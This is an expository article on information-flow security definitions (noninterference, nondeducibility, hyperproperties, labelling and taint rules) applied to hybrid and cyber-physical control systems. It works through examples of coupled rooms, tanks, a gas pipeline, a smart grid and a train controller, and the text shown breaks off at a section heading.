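# Information-flow security for cyber-physical and hybrid control systems

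## Information flow and shared physical state

Information-flow security studies what one part of a system can reveal to another part, or change in it. Access control, the older approach, specifies who may open which file or issue which command. A program can obey every such rule and still leak a secret through a side effect, for instance by taking longer to answer when the secret is a large number. Information-flow definitions require that one party's actions leave the other party's view of the system unchanged, without specifying the mechanism.

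Researchers developed these definitions for computers, often with military systems in mind. A smaller, later literature has tried to extend them to cyber-physical systems, in which computation or communication acts together with a physical process. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) gives cars, aircraft, robots and power plants as typical examples. The physical process under control, which may be as simple as a heated room, is called the *plant*. The older definitions are hard to apply to plants because two parts that exchange no messages can still affect each other through a wall, a pipe or a power line. Two plant variables have a *physical coupling* when the rate at which one changes depends on the value of the other.

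### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) represents a computer as a state machine with users, states, commands and outputs. The function *do* takes a state, a user and a command and returns the next state. The function *out* takes a state and a user and returns what the machine shows that user. A history is a sequence w of user–command pairs, starting from a fixed initial state.

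Now pick two groups of users. Call G the *source*, the party whose influence the policy limits, and G′ the *observer*, the party that this influence must not reach. Let p(w) be what remains of w after one deletes every command that a member of G issued. G does not interfere with G′ if, for every sequence w and every user in G′,

output after w = output after p(w).

In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) describes noninterference as the condition that no action by the source can influence the outputs the observer sees later.

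Later authors usually define the property without deletion, requiring that the same observer inputs produce the same observer outputs, whatever the source does. For deterministic machines the two definitions are equivalent. If two histories differ only in the source's commands, deleting those commands turns both into the same sequence. So if deletion never changes the observer's output, both histories must give the same output. Conversely, deleting the source's commands from a history produces another history with the same observer inputs, so under the later definition the observer's output stays the same.

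Goguen and Meseguer illustrate the idea with a file F. Suppose the commands that create, write, modify or delete F do not interfere with a user. Then no use of those commands changes what that user reads from F, and if F did not exist at the start, the machine will always report to that user that F does not exist.

Nobody can check infinitely many histories one at a time, so proofs rely on conditions about single steps. Rushby presents a version of a theorem that goes back to Goguen and Meseguer, the unwinding theorem. One first chooses a relation between states, "these two look alike to the observer", and then proves three things about it:

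- States that look alike give the observer the same output.
- A command by the source leads to a state that looks like the one before it.
- Any command, applied to two states that look alike, leads to two states that look alike.

If all of this holds, the machine satisfies noninterference. A type system that labels each variable as secret or public can check program text with less work.

A login program must answer differently for right and wrong guesses, so the stored password interferes with the answer. *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, gives this as a reason why the definition of noninterference is often too strong. For physical systems, a more important limitation is the function *out*. Goguen and Meseguer assume that it covers everything the system tells its users. They remark that users can presumably get information in other ways,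 outside the system, but do not attempt to describe these. Heat coming through a wall is one such way. The definition can still cover it if the temperature is included in both the state and the observer's output, and most later work on cyber-physical systems begins with a step of this kind.

### Nondeducibility

Noninterference in its original form applies to deterministic machines. In 1986 David Sutherland proposed a condition that also makes sense when a system can respond to the same inputs in several ways. Under *nondeducibility*, every observation is possible under every value of the source, so that the observer can never rule a value out. A three-line program, adapted from the Purdue slides, separates the two ideas:

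```
read x        (secret)
read y        (secret)
z := x + y    (public)
```

With x as the source, noninterference fails because changing x from 1 to 2 while y stays at 3 changes z from 4 to 5. Nondeducibility holds because an observer who sees z = 5 cannot rule out any value of x, since y could be 5 − x. Nondeducibility would also fail if a fourth line published x − y, because z and x − y sum to 2x. It can also fail when the inputs are bounded. If x and y must both lie between 0 and 10, an observer who sees z = 20 knows that both are 10.

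The properties differ here because a second secret can mask the first. The Purdue slides prove that the two properties coincide for a deterministic program with a single secret input x. Once the public inputs are fixed, only x can change the output, so any change lets the observer rule out some value of x.

A well-known weakness of nondeducibility is that it considers what is possible but ignores how probable it is. In Purdue's example, a high-clearance user writes a file letter by letter and a low-clearance user asks for the n-th letter. The system returns the true letter 99.9 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise, or always a random one if the file has no n-th letter. The system satisfies nondeducibility because every answer is possible whatever the file contains, yet the low-clearance user can read practically the whole file.

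Another objection concerns sources that react to what they see. *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2008) describes a system, built by Wittbold and Johnson, that passes the test but still lets the high user control what the low user observes by choosing each action according to a strategy. Wittbold and Johnson's remedy, nondeducibility on strategies, requires that the low user's set of possible views be the same for every strategy the high user could adopt. Van der Meyden and Zhang prove that this stronger requirement adds nothing in machines without a common clock, because the system may always delay the high user's inputs. In synchronous machines it is strictly stronger. A feedback controller is a strategy in this sense because it computes each command from its latest measurements, and all parts of a plant share the same time, so the synchronous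 result looks like the relevant one for control systems.

McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, objects that nondeducibility has no direction. If a high value is compatible with a low value, the low value is also compatible with the high one, so nondeducibility holds from high to low exactly when it holds from low to high. McLean therefore calls it a theory of information sharing. The condition does not distinguish a forbidden leak from an audit log that legitimately records what low users do. Adding time does not fully solve the problem. McLean describes a system that must write each value to a secret audit file before writing the same value to a public file. The public value correlates perfectly with an earlier secret value but does not causally depend on it, because the same low-level event produced both. McLean concludes that a breach requires both statistical and causal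 dependence.

### Claims about more than one run

Most properties that engineers verify concern one run at a time. For example, "the tank never overflows" holds if each run, checked separately, contains no overflow. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call these trace properties, where a trace is the sequence of states in a run. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces lie in the set.

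Noninterference is not a property of this kind. Whether a trace is acceptable depends on whether the system also has a matching trace, in which the source's commands are absent and the observer's events are the same. Clarkson and Schneider therefore introduce *hyperproperties*, which are sets of sets of traces. Each set in a hyperproperty describes one system that the policy permits, by all of its runs. The requirement that mean response time over all runs be under one second is also a hyperproperty. Another is robustness in control engineering, the guarantee that a disturbance will not push a system far from its expected path. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists robustness among the hyperproperties that people studied long before the name existed.

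A monitor that watches a program and stops it at the first illegal action cannot enforce noninterference, because no single run contains enough evidence of a violation. Proofs have to consider two runs together, for instance by running two copies of the system side by side (*self-composition*). Refinement, the usual way of turning a loose specification into a working program, can also introduce leaks. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may freely choose to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret, so it satisfies a policy that requires this. If an implementer removes the choice and always outputs the secret bit, every run of the new program is still a run of the old one, so all trace properties still hold, but the program now reveals the secret.

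### From secrecy to integrity

These definitions relate a source to an observer, and neither has to involve secrets. Noninterference is a confidentiality property when the source is secret data and the observer is a public output. The same formula is an integrity property when the source is untrusted commands and the observer is trusted variables, because it then requires that untrusted inputs do not affect trusted data. Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* treats both as policies stated by comparing runs. Goguen and Meseguer's file example reads naturally as integrity, since its point is that certain commands cannot corrupt what a user reads.

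The two readings use the same mathematics but concern different harms. In confidentiality, the harm is what an observer can infer, so a weaker notion such as nondeducibility may be good enough. In integrity, the harm is the change itself. Suppose that z in the three-line program is a valve setting and x is an attacker's input. Adding 5 to x moves the valve by 5, even though nobody could deduce x from the valve setting.

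*Confinement* is an integrity property of this kind. It guarantees that a controller's commands affect only the variables the controller has authority to affect. The source is the controller's command, and the observer is the set of *protected variables*, the plant variables that this controller is not supposed to affect. Influence in the opposite direction is harmless and often useful, as when a controller reads a thermometer in a room it is not allowed to heat. McLean's complaint therefore applies here, because a symmetric condition would forbid reading the thermometer as well as heating the room.

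### Hybrid programs

To state any of this about a plant one needs a notation that covers both the computer's steps and the physics. A *hybrid system* combines discrete steps with continuous change that follows differential equations. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes such systems as *hybrid programs*, which have six constructs:

- Assignment, `x := e`, sets x to the value of e instantly.
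- A test, `?Q`, changes nothing if the condition Q is true, and discards the run if Q is false.
- A differential equation, `{x' = f(x) & Q}`, lets x evolve along the equation for any length of time, including zero, as long as Q stays true throughout.
- Choice, `a ∪ b`, runs either a or b.
- Sequence, `a; b`, runs a and then b.
- Repetition, `a*`, runs a any number of times, possibly none.

Platzer's small example is a bouncing ball. With h for its height, s for its velocity, g for gravity and c for the share of speed that it keeps at each bounce, the program is

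```
( {h' = s, s' = -g & h ≥ 0}; (?h = 0; s := -c·s  ∪  ?h ≠ 0) )*
```

The ball flies under gravity and cannot pass through the floor. If the ball is on the floor when the flight phase stops, its velocity changes sign and shrinks by the factor c. If it is in the air, nothing changes and the loop lets the flight continue. The program does not determine when the flight phase stops, but the condition h ≥ 0 forces it to stop at the floor at the latest.

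The formula [a]P means that P is true after every run of the program a. Without further assumptions, the claim that the ball always stays between the floor and its starting height is false, because someone might throw the ball upwards at the start. Platzer makes the claim provable by assuming that the ball starts at rest, that gravity is positive and that c = 1.

Free choice is useful in safety proofs. If a model in which a controller can freely switch a heater on or off is safe, then any actual control rule with those options is safe too. Noninterference may not carry over from the model to the control rule in this way, as Clarkson and Schneider's secret bit shows. The duration of a differential equation is also a free choice, so a comparison between runs has to match their times. Otherwise, two runs with identical commands can end at different temperatures because one lasted longer.

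### Two rooms and one wall

The following example will serve throughout. Two rooms share an inner wall. Let x₁ and x₂ be their temperatures in degrees above the outdoor temperature, with time in hours:

x₁′ = −0.15 x₁ + 0.05 x₂ + u

x₂′ = 0.05 x₁ − 0.15 x₂ + v

The terms come from a heat balance. The right-hand side for room 1 equals −0.10 x₁ − 0.05 (x₁ − x₂) + u, where the first term is the heat loss to the outdoors and the second is the loss through the inner wall. The inputs u and v are the heating rates of rooms 1 and 2, in degrees per hour. A controller can heat only room 1, through u, and its protected variable is x₂.

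With v = 0 and u held at 1, both temperatures eventually settle and both rates are zero. The equation for room 2 then gives 0.15 x₂ = 0.05 x₁, so x₂ = x₁/3. Substituting this into the equation for room 1 gives (0.15 − 0.05/3) x₁ = 1, so the controller raises its own room by x₁ = 7.5 degrees and the neighbouring room by x₂ = 2.5 degrees.

The path to these values is also easy to find. The sum of the two temperatures obeys s′ = −0.10 s + u and the difference obeys d′ = −0.20 d + u. Solving both from a cold start and recombining them gives

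x₂(t) = 2.5 (1 − e^(−0.1t))²

and, for room 1, x₁(t) = 5 (1 − e^(−0.1t)) + 2.5 (1 − e^(−0.2t)).

| Hours after switching on | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 5.32 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 7.03 | 2.07 |
| long run | 7.50 | 2.50 |

Someone who tested the system for an hour would measure an effect of 0.02 degrees in room 2 and might well report none. The effect starts slowly because u does not appear in the equation for x₂ and has to warm room 1 first.

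These figures are also the differences between a run with u = 1 and a run with u = 0, for any starting temperatures and any heating v in room 2, provided both are the same in the two runs. Subtracting one run's equations from the other's cancels v and leaves the original equations with zero starting values. Noninterference would require the difference in x₂ to be zero at all times, but it becomes positive as soon as the heater comes on. (A heater in room 2 that reacts to room 1 could compensate, and linear control theory has exact conditions for feedback that cancels the coupling.) No message passes between the rooms' computers, so the system would satisfy noninterference if the observer saw only network traffic.

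The unwinding conditions show where the failure occurs. Suppose two states are equivalent when they have the same x₂. A command to the heater changes u but does not immediately change x₂, so the condition on the source's commands holds. The condition on all other steps fails when time passes, because two states with equal x₂ but different x₁ develop different values of x₂. Requiring equal x₁ as well does not fix this, because states with equal temperatures but different u develop different values of x₁.

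Safety in the ordinary sense is no problem at all. Written as a hybrid program, an on–off controller that reconsiders at least once an hour is

```
( (u := 0 ∪ u := 1); t := 0;
  {x₁' = -0.15x₁ + 0.05x₂ + u, x₂' = 0.05x₁ - 0.15x₂, t' = 1 & t ≤ 1} )*
```

In every run starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0, x₁ stays at or below 7.5 and x₂ at or below 2.5. If x₁ reaches 7.5 while x₂ is at most 2.5, its rate of change is at most −1.125 + 0.125 + 1 = 0. If x₂ reaches 2.5 while x₁ is at most 7.5, its rate is at most 0.375 − 0.375 = 0. Neither can therefore exceed its limit. This property has the form [a]P, and it bounds the temperature in room 2 without showing that the controller has no effect on it.

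Confinement here means plain noninterference from u to x₂, so any path from u to x₂ through the plant violates it, even though the heat reaches room 2 only by way of room 1, which the controller may affect. Rushby also treats policies that let information pass from one domain to another only through an approved intermediary. For example, information may pass from the plaintext side of an encryption unit to the network side only through the encryption device or through a bypass for message headers. Such a policy relies on the intermediary to do something to the information that passes through it, and the air in room 1 does not do this. If we counted the air as an approved intermediary, every physical coupling would become an authorised channel, and confinement would rule out nothing that matters in a building.

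Nondeducibility wrongly classifies the same rooms as secure. Suppose the occupant of room 2 knows the starting temperatures and records x₂, but does not know v, which may be any heating or cooling. For any record of x₂ and any guess about u, the first equation gives x₁, and the second then gives a v that would explain the record. The occupant therefore cannot rule out any value of u. Yet if v is unchanged, room 2 ends up 2.5 degrees warmer with u held at 1 than with the heater off.

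## Noninterference enforced by labelling variables

One way to establish noninterference for a plant is with an algorithm that explores all behaviours of a model symbolically. Barbuti, De Francesco and colleagues defined noninterference for timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. *Information flow in hybrid systems* (Lanotte, Maggiolo-Schettini and Tini, 2004) then addressed discrete programs with an analog environment. It introduced new classes of hybrid system that extend known ones while preserving their properties, and a logic for specifying information flows. Its examples use the logic to express flows and to certify that some suspicious-looking behaviour causes none.

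Lanotte and colleagues also gave a model-checking procedure, an algorithm that checks whether a system satisfies a formula of the logic. Its answer is correct whenever it terminates, but they gave a version that always terminates for only one class of systems. Some restriction is unavoidable, because no algorithm can decide for every hybrid system even whether it ever reaches a given state.

Most later work in this line labels each variable and checks the text of the model against a few rules. This check always terminates quickly, but it rejects some secure systems.

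### A definition for programs with differential equations

*Verifying Information Flow Properties of Hybrid Systems* (Prabhakar and Köpf, 2013) defines noninterference for programs much like the hybrid programs of the previous section. These programs use `if` and `while` instead of free choice and free repetition, so the starting state and the inputs determine the whole run. An input signal specifies how every input changes during each continuous phase, and therefore how long the phase lasts. Two runs with matching signals therefore have phases of equal length.

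Each input and state variable has a label, low or high. The observer sees the low variables, while high variables may carry the source's influence. In the integrity reading, an untrusted command is high and a protected variable is low. Take any two starting states with the same low values, and any two input signals with the same low parts. The program satisfies noninterference if two things hold:

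- Either both signals are valid for their starting states or neither is.
- If both are valid, the low state variables have the same values throughout both runs.

A signal is valid if the program has a run that follows it. A continuous phase may come with a condition, such as x ≤ 5, that must stay true throughout the phase. A signal that would push x past 5 before the phase ends is therefore invalid.

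### The rules

The rules adapt a type system that Volpano, Irvine and Smith published in 1996 for ordinary programs:

- An expression is high if it contains a high variable, and otherwise low.
- In an assignment `x := e`, a low x requires a low e. A high x may receive anything.
- In a continuous phase `{x₁' = e₁, …, xₙ' = eₙ & b}`, each low variable requires a low right-hand side. If any of the variables is low, the condition b must be low too.
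- The condition of an `if` or a `while` must be low if the commands inside it change a low variable.

In this language, every assignment step and every continuous phase lists all the state variables, so if any state variable is low, every condition in the program must be low.

The rule for continuous phases treats each differential equation as if it were an assignment, so if a variable x is low, every variable in its equation must also be low. This also prevents indirect flows within a phase. Because variables in a phase change simultaneously, a high variable h could otherwise influence x through another variable y, even if h does not occur in the equation for x. But if y occurs in the equation for x, y must be low, so h cannot occur in the equation for y. The same reasoning rules out longer chains of equations.

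The soundness proof uses the same fact. The equations of the low variables contain only low variables and low inputs, so they can be solved without knowing anything about the high part. Their solution is unique, so two runs with the same low starting values and low inputs agree on the low variables at every moment. The condition b also contains only low variables, so it has the same truth value in both runs, and the signals are valid in both or in neither. Prabhakar and Köpf then extend the result to whole programs by induction over the program's structure. For sequences, they also have to show that the two runs finish the first part together, since otherwise one could start the second part while the other could not.

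For a linear plant, x′ = Ax + Bu, the rules have a simple matrix form. List the low variables before the high ones. The rules then require

A = [ A₁₁ 0 ; A₂₁ A₂₂ ]  and  B = [ B₁₁ 0 ; B₂₁ B₂₂ ],

where the zeros are the blocks through which high states and high inputs would enter the low equations.

Prabhakar and Köpf's proof also assumes that every differential equation has a solution for as long as the phase lasts. The phase `{l' = 1, h' = h²}`, with l low and h high, obeys all the rules but can break this assumption. If h starts at 0, it stays at 0, but if it starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at t = 1. A signal that lasts two time units is then valid for one secret and not for the other, which violates the definition. Simplified models of real plants sometimes contain such equations, even though the plants' actual variables stay finite.

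### The labels in the two rooms

In the two rooms, the controller commands u and must not affect x₂, so u is high and x₂ is low. The equation for room 1, x₁′ = −0.15 x₁ + 0.05 x₂ + u, contains u, so x₁ must be high. The equation for room 2 contains x₁, so x₂ must also be high, which contradicts its low label. The rules correctly reject the system, since the heater does warm room 2. Labelling both temperatures high would let the system pass, but it would give up the policy, and the theorem would no longer guarantee anything about x₂.

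High labels spread along any chain of couplings. In a row of fifty rooms, a heater in the first room gives all fifty temperatures high labels. The strength of a coupling does not matter, because the rules depend only on whether a variable occurs in an equation. If the wall coupling in the example were 0.00001 instead of 0.05, x₂ would still be labelled high, even though the heater's long-run effect on room 2 would be about 0.001 degrees and would never show up in an hour-by-hour record.

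Labels can stop spreading only where influence goes one way. Suppose an upper tank drains in free fall into a lower one, and a pump also feeds the lower tank at rate u:

y₁′ = w − 0.2 y₁

y₂′ = 0.2 y₁ − 0.1 y₂ + u

The variables y₁ and y₂ are the water levels in the upper and lower tanks, and w is the inflow at the top. The equation for y₁ contains neither y₂ nor u, so u and y₂ can be high while y₁ and w stay low. This labelling satisfies the rules, which proves that the pump's controller cannot affect the upper tank. Effects through walls, power lines and pressurised pipes usually run in both directions, so each variable occurs in the other's equation and the two need the same label. The proof also depends on the equations being right. If the lower tank filled to the upper tank's outlet and water backed up, the equation for y₁ would have to include y₂.

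### Effects that cancel

Rules that check only which variables occur also reject systems in which the source has no effect at all. Put room 2 between room 1 and a third room, with identical walls on both sides, and let the controller run a heat pump that moves heat from room 3 to room 1 at rate u. Ignoring the heat from the pump's motor, the equations are

x₁′ = −0.15 x₁ + 0.05 x₂ + u

x₃′ = −0.15 x₃ + 0.05 x₂ − u

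x₂′ = 0.05 x₁ + 0.05 x₃ − 0.20 x₂ + v

The pump's effects on room 2 through its two walls cancel, so the pump never changes x₂. Adding the first two equations gives s′ = −0.15 s + 0.10 x₂ for the sum s = x₁ + x₃. This equation does not contain u, and room 2 depends on x₁ and x₃ only through s. But the rules make x₁ and x₃ high because u occurs in their equations, and x₂ high because it depends on them.

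Relabelling does not solve the problem. If x₁ and x₃ are low, noninterference fails because the pump changes them. If they are high, the definition also lets their starting values differ between the two runs, and a warmer start in either room does affect room 2. What works is a change of variables. Describe the building by x₂, s and x₁ instead of the three temperatures, label x₂ and s low and x₁ high, and every rule holds. The outcome of the check therefore depends on the coordinates in which the engineer happened to write the model. (Linear control theory has systematic ways of finding suitable coordinates, and of choosing feedback that produces such a cancellation.)

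The rejection is at least cautious, because the effects cancel only if the two walls conduct exactly equally well. If one coupling is 0.05 and the other 0.051, the pump does affect room 2.

Better rules could not eliminate all false alarms. Suppose a program performs an arbitrary computation on low variables and then, if the computation finishes, copies a high variable into a low one. The program satisfies noninterference exactly when the computation never finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. Any method that always gives a result and never accepts an insecure program must therefore reject some secure ones.

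### Switches and durations

A secret can also leak without appearing in any assignment or equation that changes a low variable. In an example from Prabhakar and Köpf, a low variable x increases at rate 1 if a high input u is positive and at rate 2 otherwise. Neither equation contains u, but anyone who watches x can tell whether u is positive. The rule for conditions is meant to prevent this kind of leak, called an implicit flow.

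The moment at which a phase ends can reveal much more than a sign. Suppose perfect insulation separates the two rooms, and a boiler heats room 2 at rate w until a sensor in room 1 measures 5 degrees:

```
w := 1; {x₁' = -0.1x₁ + u, x₂' = -0.1x₂ + w & x₁ ≤ 5}; ?x₁ = 5;
w := 0; {x₁' = -0.1x₁ + u, x₂' = -0.1x₂ + w}
```

Neither u nor x₁ appears in any assignment to w or in the equation for x₂. From a cold start with constant u, room 1 follows x₁ = 10u(1 − e^(−0.1t)), so the boiler cuts out after 6.9 hours if u = 1 and after 2.9 hours if u = 2. An occupant of room 2 who notes the cut-out time T can calculate the command exactly, as u = 0.5/(1 − e^(−0.1T)). Integrity is also harmed, because room 2 has reached 5 degrees when the heating stops if u = 1, but only 2.5 degrees if u = 2.

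The rules reject this program because its first phase changes the low variable x₂ under a condition on the high variable x₁. The program is also insecure under the definition, because it fails the requirement about validity. A signal whose first phase lasts four hours is valid if u = 1 but not if u = 2, because room 1 would have passed 5 degrees by then.

How much a switching time reveals depends on the precision of the observer's clock. An occupant who can only tell that the boiler stopped between the second and third hours learns that u was between 1.93 and 2.76. Köpf, with researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, analysed timed automata watched by observers with imprecise clocks, treating the clock's precision as a parameter. Giving attackers less accurate clocks is a common defence against timing attacks on computers, although several attacks have got around it. Timing leaks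 do not appear in a model without time. In *Real-Time Information Flow Analysis*, Focardi presents two case studies in which the untimed specification is secure but the timed one may contain covert timing channels.

### A checker for Simulink models

Many control engineers draw their models in Simulink and Stateflow, graphical tools for block diagrams and state machines, rather than write them as programs. *Detecting Security Leaks in Hybrid Systems with Information Flow Analysis* (Nguyen, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) presents an open-source checker for a restricted set of such models. The checker treats a model as several hybrid automata that run in parallel. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equations. A transition between modes fires when a condition, called the guard, becomes true, and it may also reset variables.

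The checker turns each rule into an inequality between labels. For the two rooms, it would require the label of u to be no higher than that of x₁, and x₁ and x₂ to have the same label. It represents these constraints as arrows in a graph that also has nodes for "high" and "low". A path from "high" to "low" is a violation, and the checker prints the path so that the designer can find the components responsible.

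The tool uses the same graph to infer labels that the designer left out. Variables on a common cycle must share a label, so labelling either x₁ or x₂ determines the other's label. If some labels remain undetermined, the tool prompts the designer for more. The running time grows linearly with the size of the model.

Checking the automata separately saves work, because combining them into a single machine multiplies their modes. It also avoids one kind of false alarm. Suppose that two rooms are fully insulated from each other and a thermostat switches the heater in room 1 according to x₁, so nothing in room 1 affects room 2. Prabhakar and Köpf's rules still reject the combined program, because each phase lists both temperatures and so no condition may depend on x₁. Nguyen and colleagues can put each room in its own automaton. The automata share no variables and each one passes, so a theorem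 extends the result to the whole system. Within one automaton, their rules allow a transition with a high guard only if it resets no low variable and the low variables evolve the same way before and after it.

The checker was tested on two systems that earlier researchers had analysed. One is a simplified model of the gas pipeline from Russia through Ukraine to the European Union, in which only the flow into Ukraine is observable. When Ukraine wants more gas and the EU wants correspondingly less, gas moves from the EU branch to the Ukrainian one, which takes less time than a delivery from Russia. An observer in Ukraine can therefore learn about EU demand from how soon the extra gas arrives. The checker rejected the model because the Ukrainian flow, volume and clock all depend on EU demand through guards. Without labels on the Ukrainian variables, it inferred that all of them should be high.

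The other system is the FREEDM smart grid, with two neighbouring transformers that each have a battery and a connection to a larger grid. Only the power exchanged with the larger grid is public. The checker found an assignment that computes this public value from private demand and generation. It also found a guard that depends on how full the batteries are. An observer who sees the public value rise steadily can infer that at least one battery is full.

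In both cases the tool found leaks that other researchers had already found, which supports the claim that it catches real ones. Neither case includes a harmless model, so the results do not show how often the tool rejects one. The pipeline case also does not test how labels spread through physics. In its model, the gas volume at each location depends only on the flow rate there, and no pressure links one location to another, so the leak runs entirely through the controllers' guards.

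Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge false alarms, but their only examples are contrived algebraic expressions, such as assigning h × 0 to a low variable or guarding a transition with h > h + 2, and they assume that models contain no such expressions. The heat pump contains none and still triggers a false alarm. *Information Flow Analysis of Combined Simulink/Stateflow Models* presents an analysis that needs more computation. It collects the timing and switching conditions along each path through a discrete model and uses a model checker to decide whether they can all hold together. This removes alarms about paths that no run can take. It would not help with the heat pump, where heat flows along both paths and the two flows sum to zero.

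### Taint tracking in a single run

All of these checks happen before the system runs. A monitor that watches only one run cannot enforce noninterference. *A Semantic Framework for Direct Information Flows in Hybrid-Dynamic Systems* (Amir-Mohammadian, 2021) therefore covers only direct flows, which pass through assignments and differential equations, and ignores what the outcomes of tests reveal. Programmers often track such flows by *taint*. Secret data are marked, every value computed from marked data is marked too, and the monitor stops the program before a marked value reaches a public variable.

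Such a monitor should guarantee *explicit secrecy*, a property that Schoepe, Balliu, Pierce and Sabelfeld introduced for ordinary programs. Each run of a program follows a path determined by which tests succeed. The definition keeps that path fixed and applies its assignments and equations to other starting states with the same public values but different secrets, even if the tests would have come out differently from those states. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if the public values it produces along the fixed path never depend on the secrets.

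Explicit secrecy neither implies noninterference nor follows from it. With h secret and l public, the hybrid program `(?h = 0; l := 1) ∪ (?h ≠ 0; l := 2)` reveals whether h is zero, but satisfies explicit secrecy because each branch assigns a constant. Conversely, `(?h = 0; l := h) ∪ (?h ≠ 0; l := 0)` always sets l to 0 and reveals nothing, but violates explicit secrecy because one branch copies h.

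Amir-Mohammadian's example is a model of the European Train Control System. A train at position x, with speed v and acceleration a, has permission to travel as far as position m:

```
( (?m - x < s; a := -b  ∪  ?m - x ≥ s; a := c);
  k := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, k' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ k ≤ d} )*
```

The controller brakes at rate b once the train is within distance s of m, and otherwise accelerates at rate c. The timer k forces a new decision after at most d time units. Anyone with a tracking device can measure x, v, a and k, so these are public, while m, s, b, c and d are secret. The analysis finds direct leaks of b and c because the controller assigns them to the public acceleration a. The taint rules block both assignments. If a were also secret, the rules would instead block the continuous phase, because v′ = a would taint the public speed v. The paper reports no direct flow from m, s or d.

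An observer can still estimate m − s from the position where the train starts to brake. Braking starts at the first decision where m − x is less than s, so the estimate is off by at most the distance covered since the previous decision. For a train travelling at 30 metres per second that decides at least once a second, the error is up to about 30 metres. Explicit secrecy deliberately does not count this as a leak, because the information passes through a test.

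Whether d leaks is less clear. In the formal definition, the outcomes of tests come from the fixed run, but the condition on a continuous phase is checked again for each alternative starting state. The public timer k can reach any value up to d, so two different values of d allow different sets of observations. Therefore d is a leak under a literal reading of the definition, although the paper does not list it as one. The soundness theorem for the taint rules has the same problem. The phase `{x' = 1 & x ≤ h}`, with x public and h secret, passes the taint rule, yet the values that x can reach depend on h. The proof does not account for this dependence because it compares phases of the same duration.

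For a plant, taint tracking covers physical coupling but misses switching. In the two rooms, taint passes from u through both equations to x₂, and the rules block the continuous phase. But they allow the boiler cut-out, so an untrusted heater in room 1 could turn off the heating in room 2. A monitor on a real system can also do less than one in the model, because its software can refuse to write a value to an actuator but cannot stop heat from crossing a wall.

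### Labels on the computer side

Liu, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Through Verifiable Information Flow Control*, label the computer's hardware and software but not the plant's equations. The labels limit how low-integrity information can influence high-integrity control decisions. They aim to stop an attacker who gets into a system such as a self-driving car through a network connection from affecting safety-critical control. Suh, Campbell and Myers, in *Safety Assurance of Cyber-Physical Systems Through Secure and Verifiable Information Flow Control*, describe the project's target as collision avoidance in autonomous driving. They label individual hardware signals and check the flows between them before the hardware runs.

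The design combines Jif (a version of Java with security labels), SecVerilog (a hardware description language with labels) and HyperFlow (a labelled processor). Liu and colleagues built a mobile robot as a model of a self-driving system and tested it with an attack. The experiment did not use HyperFlow, because they had not yet adapted Java and Jif to it, so it did not test the full chain from hardware to control decision.

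In the two-room example, one could use these labels to prove that an untrusted program never determines the value of u. The labels would not limit how u affects room 2, because that effect passes through the wall, which is not part of any program or circuit.

Labels inside the computer also cannot establish that a sensor reading is true, because an attacker can make the sensor give a false reading. Liu and colleagues therefore add a statistical check that compares several sensors with each other and with map data. The check models ordinary noise as Gaussian and an attacker's interference as uniform, an assumption that fails if the attacker makes false readings resemble ordinary noise.

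## Nondeducibility in event models of pipelines and power grids

Bruce McMillin and his students at Missouri University of Science and Technology describe a plant by discrete events, such as "the flow at A rises", instead of the differential equations that labelling rules use. They keep only a conservation law from the physics and apply definitions that computer-security researchers had developed for software. Akella et al. (2010) analyse a gas pipeline and an electricity grid this way in *Analysis of Information Flow Security in Cyber-physical Systems*, and conclude that the physical and computational parts of a system can together both protect and divulge information.

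### A hidden valve change

The pipeline in Akella (2009), in *Information flow properties for cyber-physical systems*, has three operators. C receives gas from the supplier, and the pipes of A and B branch off from C's. Treating the gas as incompressible, Akella writes the conservation law as

f_C = f_A + f_B.

Suppose 100 units of gas flow through C, 60 to A and 40 to B. A then opens a valve and secretly increases its draw to 70. If the supplier makes up the difference, the flow at C rises to 110, and anyone who can read the meters at B and C can work out that A takes 110 − 40 = 70. If the supply stays at 100, B's flow falls to 30, and B notices from its own meter. Encrypting A's command would not hide the change in either case.

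Someone who can read only the meter at C cannot tell whether a rise from 100 to 110 came from A or from B, just as a value of z = x + y in the three-line program could come from many values of x. Nondeducibility holds for this observer because the unknown flow to B masks the flow to A, but it fails for B, who knows the flow to B.

### The pipeline as a process

Akella writes the pipeline in Security Process Algebra (SPA), a notation for systems that run side by side and exchange signals. It describes a system as a process that performs named actions:

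- `a.E` performs the action a and then behaves as E.
- `E + F` behaves either as E or as F.
- `E | F` runs E and F side by side. If one of them offers an output, written `'a`, and the other the matching input `a`, the two can combine into an internal step that outsiders cannot identify.
- `E \ H` behaves as E but cannot perform any action in the set H.

Every action is either high or low, H is the set of all high actions, and the observer sees only low ones. A system E satisfies *bisimulation-based nondeducibility on compositions* (BNDC) if, for every process Π that performs only high actions,

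E \ H ≈ (E | Π) \ H.

The left side is the system when no high user acts, and the right side is the system while the high user Π interacts with it. The sign ≈ means that each side can match every visible step of the other, ignoring internal steps, and that the two sides remain matched afterwards. If the two sides are equivalent, the observer cannot tell whether any high user is active, either from the events that occur or from the events that remain possible.

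Akella first checks the pipeline by hand. A and C cooperate and want to hide their dealings from B, so their actions are high and B's are low:

```
E = hA . hC . 'lB . E  +  lB . ('hA + 'hC) . E
```

In the first branch, A makes a change, C makes a coordinated change, and B's flow changes as a result. In the second branch, B makes a change that affects A or C. Let Π be the process `'hA . 'hC`, which triggers the changes at A and C. On the left side of the BNDC formula, the first branch cannot start because `hA` is in H, so the output `'lB` never occurs. On the right side, Π supplies both triggers, and `'lB` occurs after two internal steps. B therefore sees a flow change that could not happen if A and C were idle, so the pipeline violates BNDC.

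### What the automatic check established

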